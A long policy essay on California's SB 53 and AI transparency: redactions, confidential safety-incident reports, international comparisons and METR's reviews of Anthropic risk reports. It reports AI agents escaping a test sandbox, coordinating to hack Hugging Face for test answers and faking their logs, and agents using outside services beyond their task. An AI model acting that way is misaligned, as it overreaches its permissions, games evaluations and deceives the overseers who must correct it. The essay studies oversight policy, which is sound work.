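SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. By early December, news outlets seem to have reported no penalties under the law and no public disputes over redactions. This is weak evidence that developers have complied, because California keeps no public register of redactions and improper ones are hard to detect from outside.

It is hard to tell which of the year's omissions counted as redactions under SB 53. OpenAI left exploit details out of its account of Astra's hacking abilities, but developers can omit many such details by writing a short summary, without redacting anything. Anthropic did redact parts of its Risk Reports, but those reports may contain material that SB 53 never required it to publish.

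*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Attorney General Rob Bonta has also backed a new bill with a state senator to slow AI development and manage its risks better (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

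California could still make the existing law more demanding. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. As the report describes it, the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. For redactions, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. If frameworks had to be more detailed, a developer that wanted to hide something would more often have to redact it and give a reason, instead of leaving it out.

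### Commercial and safety secrets under the same rule

SB 53 makes most redactions visible, which is an improvement on silent deletion. In Pozen's terms, the gaps are shallow secrets, since people know that something has been withheld and can at least challenge the redaction.

The law only partly meets Thompson's demand for a public defence of secrecy, because a developer does not have to name the person responsible for a redaction or set a date for reviewing it. If a developer redacts a passage explaining how a filter works and later replaces the filter, the law does not require it to restore the passage, and it may destroy the original after five years.

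The more serious fault is that SB 53 has the same rule for commercial secrets as for dangerous ones. A California State Senate press release from Wiener's office describes the redactions as a way to protect intellectual property, without mentioning safety. Under Kant's test, withholding findings for commercial reasons is defensible only if outsiders can still judge the danger without the missing details. SB 53 has no such condition, so a developer could hide a finding about biological weapons from the people at risk if it qualified as a trade secret.

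Developers need some protection, since they might not design better tests if rivals could copy them for free. But this justifies hiding how a test works, not whether the model passed. A better rule would let developers redact trade secrets only if readers could still judge the risk from the remaining text, and would make them state the ground for each redaction. The California Legislature had some reason to adopt such a rule, since it declared in SB 53 that greater transparency can advance competition.

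A reasonable objection to giving officials the unredacted text is that each additional copy of a dangerous passage could be stolen. SB 1047 exempted safety protocols from public records requests, but an exemption does not prevent hacking. The risk of theft is a good reason to restrict who reads a list of dangerous laboratory tasks and where they read it, but a poor reason to keep a trade secret from the Attorney General, because leaking a trade secret would normally do no more harm than helping a competitor.

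## Confidential reports to governments

SB 53 requires developers to send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services two kinds of reports that the public never receives. Large developers must report on the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, and all frontier developers must report the most serious safety incidents. The law does not require developers to show officials what they redact.

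### What the state receives

Developers often use a model internally, for example to write code or run experiments, before they release it. Under section 22757.12(d), a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The office has no express power to reject the schedule.

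The duty to summarise assessments does not directly require a developer to make them. But the developer's published framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, and the developer must follow that framework. The power to redact covers only published documents, so it does not apply to these summaries. The ban on misleading statements does apply, because it is not limited to public statements. As with the published summaries, the developer decides what is important enough to include.

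A frontier developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
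4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. An ordinary report can be short, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use. Developers and members of the public report incidents through the same confidential portal, which is linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

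California might eventually receive fewer of these reports. The office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer could then comply with the federal standard instead, even if that standard doesn't require any reports to California.

### Who may read the reports

SB 53 exempts both kinds of report from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request documents from state agencies. It also exempts reports from employees who use its whistleblower protections. An exemption removes the public's right to demand a document but does not by itself forbid the agency from releasing it. The law is stricter about internal-use summaries, which the office may show only to personnel with "a specific need to know".

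| Document | Express power to share it | Yearly report from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary | None | Not mentioned |
| Critical safety incident report | With the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Anonymised, combined information from the Office of Emergency Services |
| Employee's report | With the same recipients | Anonymised, combined information from the Attorney General |

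Neither the provision on sharing nor the provision on yearly reports mentions the internal-use summaries. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports, but only to protect the summaries. This omission does not bar the office from sharing them, and a legislator could ask for one and argue that overseeing the law creates a need to know. But "personnel" sounds much more like the state's own staff than members of the Legislature, so a legislator may have no clearer right to read a summary than a journalist has.

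Even incident reports may not reach the Legislature, because officials can choose whether to share them. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. A company's commercial interests can therefore weigh against telling legislators about an incident.

The first yearly report on incidents is due to the Legislature and the Governor in 2027. SB 53 does not exempt it from the Public Records Act, so the public should be able to read it too. The report must omit anything that would compromise the same four interests. So few companies build frontier models that it may be hard to describe an incident without identifying the developer. If the office publishes only totals to avoid this, the public will learn whether incidents are becoming more common, but not whether the developers or the office handled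 them well.

### How a public report became a confidential one

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made the internal assessments public and sent incident reports to the Attorney General. Amendments in early September replaced publication with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. They also narrowed some incident categories to cover only incidents that result in harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

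The committee heard the amended bill on September 11. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing, records Scott Wiener telling members about the switch to confidential reports. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked how they could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that it had built-in protections, such as the right to redact trade secrets and confidential reporting for unreleased models. Nobody at the hearing asked why the public should lose access to the assessments. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

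Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, testified that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the Governor's administration and other interested parties. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The two accounts are compatible, since the industry was one of the interested parties.

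Some confidentiality was defensible, because an assessment of an unreleased model could describe a dangerous ability before anyone outside the company had prepared for it, or reveal a weakness in the company's monitoring. But the Legislature already let developers redact dangerous passages from documents about released models. It could similarly have required them to publish the conclusions of their internal assessments and send the details to the state, but it made the whole summary confidential instead.

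### The Legislature's reason for secrecy

California's constitution gives people a right of access to the writings of public officials and agencies. A new statute that limits this right must include findings that identify the interest it protects and show why that interest needs protection. The Legislature made these findings in section 6 of SB 53, reasoning that incident reports, internal assessments and employees' reports might include details whose release would endanger the public or make it harder to deal with an incident.

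This law justifies secrecy publicly, which is close to what Thompson asks of officials. Elected representatives made the decision, and anyone can read their reason, dispute it and campaign to change the law. People also know which kinds of document the state is withholding, so in Pozen's terms the secrets are fairly shallow. A developer's own explanation for a redaction has much less authority, because the company is judging its own case.

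However, that some reports may contain dangerous information does not explain why all of them should be exempt in full. A summary concluding that a company's internal use poses little risk gets the same protection as one describing how a model could escape the company's monitoring. No official has to explain why a particular report is still too dangerous to release, and the exemption has no expiry date.

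Section 6 also does not mention trade secrets or innovation, although Wiener presented the confidential route as a protection for companies when Dixon asked about innovation. One senator's answer cannot establish why the legislature voted as it did. But if legislators would have kept the assessments public without companies' commercial concerns, the finding left out a purpose their decision depended on. Under Kant's test, that purpose belongs in the maxim. Had the finding stated it, Californians could have debated whether protecting companies' commercial interests was a good enough reason to hide information about catastrophic risk, which is a harder question than whether to hide instructions from attackers.

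### The hacks that the law did not cover

SB 53's incident reporting faced its first major test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing exploited a software flaw, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards.

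*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered California's disclosure rules. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that OpenAI's hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned about it because the companies involved chose to disclose it.

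The first three kinds of incident did not apply because nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The July 2025 draft had a wider definition, but legislators later limited some categories to actual harm.

The fourth kind is less clear because it does not require anyone to be hurt. Agents that fake their logs seem to be deceiving their developer. The hack happened during an evaluation, but SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill. Someone could also argue that the episode showed an increased catastrophic risk, since the law's definition of that risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the agents were trying to get test answers, which is far less serious than mass death or a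 billion dollars in damage. The state evidently took the narrower view, though a broader one would also have been reasonable.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI company. That is sensible, because an agency that received a report of every minor breach might miss the important ones. But an attack on another company by hundreds of agents, without their developer's knowledge, is not minor, and a state would want that kind of warning before someone gets hurt.

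The duty to send internal-use summaries did not depend on the definition of an incident. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face. A summary may have warned state officials about this activity, or OpenAI may not have reported it, perhaps because it did not regard testing a model as internal use. The confidentiality rules prevent the public from learning which happened, even though knowing would not help an attacker. Citizens therefore cannot find out what officials did with any warning, or ask OpenAI why it did not give one.

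In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but would not obviously cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that costly new safeguards could also hold back OpenAI's smaller competitors. That is a reason to examine the proposal's details, but the gap in the law exists regardless of OpenAI's motives.

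Governor Newsom then issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18. It asked state agencies how to change several laws, including how to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those that companies had recently reported. The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them, they would:

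- expand the reporting of safety incidents;
- have the state set baseline standards, and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment;
- require verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency;
- let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

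These are still only recommendations. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wider reporting would fix the problem Snow described, that the state had no right to be told. The public would not automatically learn more, because the new incident reports would also be exempt from public records requests unless legislators changed that rule. Without a wider definition, the first yearly report could correctly list no critical safety incidents for a year in which AI agents from several companies hacked outside systems.

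Attorney General Rob Bonta has used other powers to get information. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena as part of an inquiry it opened in September. In November Bonta sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026)). A subpoena can obtain evidence missing from confidential reports, and a lawsuit may bring some of it into open court. But both come after the event, and Bonta's office could investigate only once it knew something had happened.

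### Confidential access in Europe, Washington and London

The European Union requires developers to tell officials more than California does. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a 2025 code of practice explains how they can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. By the time signatories put such a model on the European market, they must give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the risks they assessed and the safeguards they chose. The report must be unredacted unless a national security law requires redactions. Under California's SB 53, officials see only the published version of what a developer writes about a released model.

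Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Like SB 53, the European rules protect commercial secrets from the public, but they do not let a developer cite those secrets to withhold a passage from the regulator.

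The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack involving the model, even if no one is injured. It is less clear how this applies to an attack by a model that is not yet on the European market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers for failing to meet their duties under the Act.

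In the United States, federal access depends mostly on companies' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the body now called CAISI test major models before and after release, but no general federal law requires them to. In October, Duball described companies as starting to adopt a "self-regulatory" safety framework that President Trump laid out. The news site Forkast reports that OpenAI attended a voluntary testing meeting under a White House framework on August 3, the same day state attorneys general demanded that it preserve its records.

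On that day the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee also had to ask OpenAI for a briefing, following reports about the hack (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)). They wanted to know how the models had got around the safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner, because they did not have those answers even if federal testers did.

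Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models with developers' cooperation and has no statutory right to demand access to them. It has been fairly willing to publish what it finds. According to a letter to OpenAI from Rep. Casar's office, the institute disclosed on August 4 two unsanctioned actions by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. During cybersecurity tests, the agents had engaged with real outside accounts and services, which the task did not require. The disclosure gave citizens information for judging both OpenAI's model and the institute's own tests. But a tester that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid offending them, and the public cannot easily tell what it has decided not to publish.

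| | What officials receive | Is it compulsory? | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Internal-use summaries and reports of critical incidents | Yes | Yearly anonymised information about incidents |
| European Union | Full model reports and reports of serious incidents | Yes, though the code is one way to comply | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| US federal government | Access to models for testing | Generally no | What CAISI and the developer choose to publish |
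| United Kingdom | Access to models for testing | No | What the institute and the developer choose to publish |

### Whether an informed government is enough

Defenders of confidential reporting can argue that citizens do not need to read the reports themselves. Very few people could evaluate an assessment of whether a model might sabotage its developer's monitoring, and voters in a democracy elect representatives partly to examine such things for them. Officials can also act on a confidential report by asking questions, warning a hospital or starting an investigation, whereas publishing the report would let attackers read it too.

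This argument is strong when the details are dangerous. Citizens have more reason to trust a developer if they know that a competent public authority has seen the evidence than if they know only that the developer is satisfied. On Rawls's account, people in a just society must know or reasonably believe that their institutions satisfy the principles they accept. A reasonable belief can rest on someone else's inspection. For example, most people who fly reasonably trust the aircraft without having read its safety records.

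People who trust an inspector need some evidence that the inspector does the job. Airline passengers have public accident statistics and published investigations. Californians will have no comparable evidence about how the Office of Emergency Services handles internal-use summaries. Voters could not tell whether staff studied each summary and pressed the developer for answers or filed it unread, so they could not reward good work or punish neglect.

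The state also has its own interests. Newsom boasted in his executive order that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, and a governor who wants them to stay could be tempted to go easy on them. This is a problem even without reason to suspect any particular official, because citizens would have no way of noticing if it happened.

The argument from representation also assumes that representatives see the evidence. SB 53 sends it to an agency under the Governor and gives the Legislature no express access to internal-use summaries. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that examined the bill, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the chair of that committee cannot tell, ordinary voters are unlikely to be able to, and it is hard to argue that elected representatives are checking compliance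 on their behalf.

Congress faced a similar problem with intelligence agencies, whose work often cannot be public. After investigations in the 1970s exposed assassination plots and spying on Americans, each house set up a permanent intelligence committee with staff cleared to read secret documents. The law now requires the executive branch to keep these committees informed. Members can question officials and control the agencies' budgets, and the full Senate can vote to release classified information even if the president objects.

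The system has sometimes worked as its defenders hope. The Senate committee spent years examining the CIA's records on its detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. In 2014 it published a summary of about 500 pages, which concluded that the agency had repeatedly given Congress and the White House inaccurate information about the programme. Most of the study, which runs to more than 6,000 pages, is still secret, but the public learned enough to judge the CIA and, to some extent, the committee, whose Republican members published their own objections.

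Confidential reporting has also failed badly, as it did with section 215 and with President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping. The administration told only a few members of Congress about the wiretapping. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he could not properly evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and was not allowed to consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof that he had raised concerns. The administration could claim that it had told Congress, but voters got almost none of the protection that telling Congress is supposed to provide.

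California's arrangement is weaker than the federal one in two respects. First, the intelligence committees can demand original records, while the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that companies write about themselves. A committee could not have discovered the CIA's inaccuracies by reading only the CIA's summaries. Second, the intelligence committees consist of elected politicians from both parties, at least some of whom usually have a reason to embarrass the administration, while the readers of an internal-use summary may all work for the same governor.

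California can safely publish much more of what citizens need to know than an intelligence agency can. Revealing a spy's name can get someone killed, but a list of which developers sent their summaries on time would not help anyone build a weapon. The office could publish that list each year, along with the schedule each developer chose, how often staff asked for more information, and whether they referred anything to the Attorney General. It could also show the summaries to a small legislative committee with technical staff. Citizens would still rely on other people to read the evidence, but they would have some basis for deciding whether to trust those people.

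## Outside reviewers who see the unredacted evidence

Some developers show their evidence to an independent outside reviewer, as well as to officials, to be read on the public's behalf. The reviewer publishes its own conclusions, though the developer usually keeps the right to remove confidential details from them. Readers then learn whether a well-informed outsider agrees with the company, but they may not learn all the reasons.

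The best-documented reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The reviews mostly concern dangers from the models themselves, such as sabotage, or from AI speeding up AI research. The first risk report METR reviewed explicitly left out the danger of models helping novices make biological weapons. But the same arrangement could cover misuse rules. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio as another evaluator.

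### Four questions about redactions

In a 2025 report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team and samples of test data. It put further questions to staff in writing and in interviews, including whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, but it could not publish the answers.

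Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions as well, and to answer four questions about them.

| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Scope: what did Anthropic remove? | Fairly little, mostly technical details about training, training data, differences between models and internal research. Anthropic marked every gap where it occurred. |
| Justification: are the stated reasons sound? | Yes. The missing material fits the two public reasons, which were preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. |
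| Balance: do the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency? | Yes. In each case, publication would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have made things worse. |
| Materiality: do any of them affect METR's assessment of the report's claims? | Only an estimate of how much more computing went into Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. |

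The answer on scope fills a gap in SB 53, because METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions and could check that Anthropic had made no unmarked cuts.

Reviewers help readers most by saying whether the redactions are material, because readers mainly want to know whether the missing passages would change their minds. METR thought the computing estimate mattered and recommended that Anthropic summarise it. The final report disclosed that METR had received such an estimate and added some detail on the two models. Readers did not get the number, but they knew what kind of evidence was missing and who had seen it.

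METR's answers on justification and balance are harder for outsiders to assess. METR accepted that the redacted details would plausibly benefit competitors and judged that the public lost little by not having them. SB 53 has no such balancing test for trade secrets, so METR's check was stricter than the law requires. But METR did the balancing on the public's behalf, and someone who gave more weight to transparency could not redo it.

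METR agreed overall that the risk was low. Its review also improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, but the published version lists 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

### METR's reviews from March to October 2026

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. Anthropic had since revised the report, so METR published a review of each version and an appendix explaining how the two reviews differed. This is good practice, because readers otherwise see only the outcome of a private negotiation between the developer and the reviewer.

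The May review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR (2026) responded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR published this criticism after Anthropic had given it non-public material for the review, which is some evidence that METR does not just say what the companies that give it access want to hear.

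That review also exposed a weakness in the four questions. As under SB 53, a check on redactions misses anything the developer never included. According to METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions. But METR relied heavily on evidence that was not in the report, and it did not review Anthropic's decision to leave that evidence out.

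METR then tried the arrangement with several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

METR had less control over a summary it wrote in September for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card. METR (2026) says that it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model.

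In October, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or stopped its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept their conclusions.

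The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic had given METR the internal version of the report, which included examples left out of the public one. These examples led METR to believe that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In 2025 METR had found that readers lost little from the redactions, but this time the public version alone would have left them too optimistic. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold each example, since a detailed account of a monitoring failure could help someone repeat it. But it could have published METR's general point that the monitoring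 looked worse in the full evidence without revealing the examples.

### The November 2026 assessment

METR's most ambitious project at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

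METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR's team was not unanimous.

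Some of the evidence is public and comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one measure of capability. Scores on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes other developers' models, the figure falls to 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain.

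METR had better evidence than this, but could not publish most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table lists what METR could and could not discuss. The withheld material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the withheld information.

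Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

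Anthropic's reason for the redactions goes beyond ordinary trade secrecy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that AI development was moving dangerously fast and called on companies to slow down. If he is right, a method for speeding up AI research is itself dangerous, and publishing it could put everyone at greater risk. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals. It's easy to see how a training technique could help a competitor, but less obvious that a forecast of Anthropic's own progress would.

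The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters particularly because it bears on whether research will keep getting faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) regretted that Anthropic had removed it, but still thought a heavily redacted assessment much better than none. The data on public models alone could be explained by a single jump in capability and otherwise steady progress. That explanation no longer fitted once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, and nobody outside the company could have discovered this without its help.

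### Public and private statements about a factor of two

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, so it could compare the company's public and internal statements about its research speed. Brinsa describes how those statements differed.

| Source | Position on whether AI had doubled the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Public Risk Report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
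| Private Risk Report | The central estimate was just below two, and more likely too high than too low. But "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". |
| METR, using the private figures | One of the leading indicators implied 1.97, so "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two" |

The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate, so it was not false. But a reader was unlikely to guess from it that Anthropic thought it might already have passed two. A competitor would have learned nothing about training models from that doubt, so the company's reason for its later redactions does not apply to this omission.

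The number matters because Anthropic's recently revised threshold for automated research depends on how much AI speeds up that research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought the company already appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

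METR's October figure does not prove that Anthropic was wrong in August, because it compares two periods, includes causes other than AI, and draws on later data. Still, an early-warning threshold is of little use if nobody learns that it has been reached. Anthropic held the evidence, wrote the threshold, and decided that its models had not reached it. The public got a second opinion nearly four months after the date in question, and only because Anthropic had given METR access.

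### Expert judgement or published evidence

Anthropic set out its case for this model of oversight on October 15. It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems about as well as the company does.

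Anthropic had already begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. According to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, six people received company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team.

Three weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that expert access would not be enough. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity about the danger that people lose control of AI. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" companies' claims about this danger, because scientists have no settled way to measure it and the claims are too vague to verify. In Cotra's view, the world first needs much more concrete evidence, and reviewers should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions.

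Readers would still have to trust that a reviewer was not lying, but they should be able to read the evidence on hard scientific questions and form their own view instead of relying on the reviewer's judgement.

Cotra gives three reasons for this. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety practices from public documents. Scientists outside the industry have different incentives, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees do from moving fast. Published evidence also lets other experts judge the reviewers. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether it investigated well, and a company could hire a friendly reviewer.

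An accountant can vouch for a company's books without publishing every invoice, because accountants share detailed standards and readers know roughly what a clean audit means. Anthropic's model of outside review works well for questions of that kind, such as whether a filter was running on every platform or whether a redacted passage really was a list of laboratory tasks. A reviewer could reliably confirm either one. But whether models have dramatically accelerated research is a matter of interpretation. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Since experts who have seen all the evidence are still unsure, other experts could add something by examining it too.

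Anthropic could reply that the November evidence is an unusually hard case. Cotra's first reason is strongest for safety techniques, which everyone benefits from sharing, but this evidence was partly about how to speed up AI progress. Cotra also accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property and that perfect transparency is impossible. METR's report on the hack of Hugging Face, for example, explained its methods but did not include its prompts. Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as its authors could, which is not true of the November assessment.

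Cotra's argument applies differently to misuse, where some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. A reviewer's judgement may then be the best available substitute for publishing it, but that doesn't justify relying on a reviewer when a detail is only commercially sensitive.

### The British Parliament's request

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full November assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company a week to supply it or explain each redaction.

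White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White gave one reason for all the redactions, that the information is "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

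Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne understood the case for not publishing commercial information, but pointed out that this "does not preclude" showing the information in confidence to a parliamentary committee. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforces a worry that AI companies put competing with one another ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's stated purpose is to keep the information from other developers, and a committee that keeps the report confidential would not reveal it to them. If the company refuses the second request too, it will need another reason, most likely that the committee might leak the report or lose it to hackers. Even specialists face this risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though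 it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few members and a technical adviser read the report in a secure room, as Illinois lets developers require of their auditors.

The committee is not a regulator, and the letters are only requests. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. An elected body that can compel disclosure would not have to rely on Anthropic's continuing assessment of a trade-off in which the company has such a large stake.

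### When a reviewer can stand in for the public

People have good reason to rely on a reviewer's conclusions if the reviewer is independent, the developer cannot veto those conclusions, and readers learn what the developer cut. The reviewer also needs enough access to find problems the developer did not point out. METR's record is good on some of these conditions and mixed on others.

Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR received commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it can evidently raise money elsewhere. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during that period or earlier, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed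 this, and a colleague who had no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

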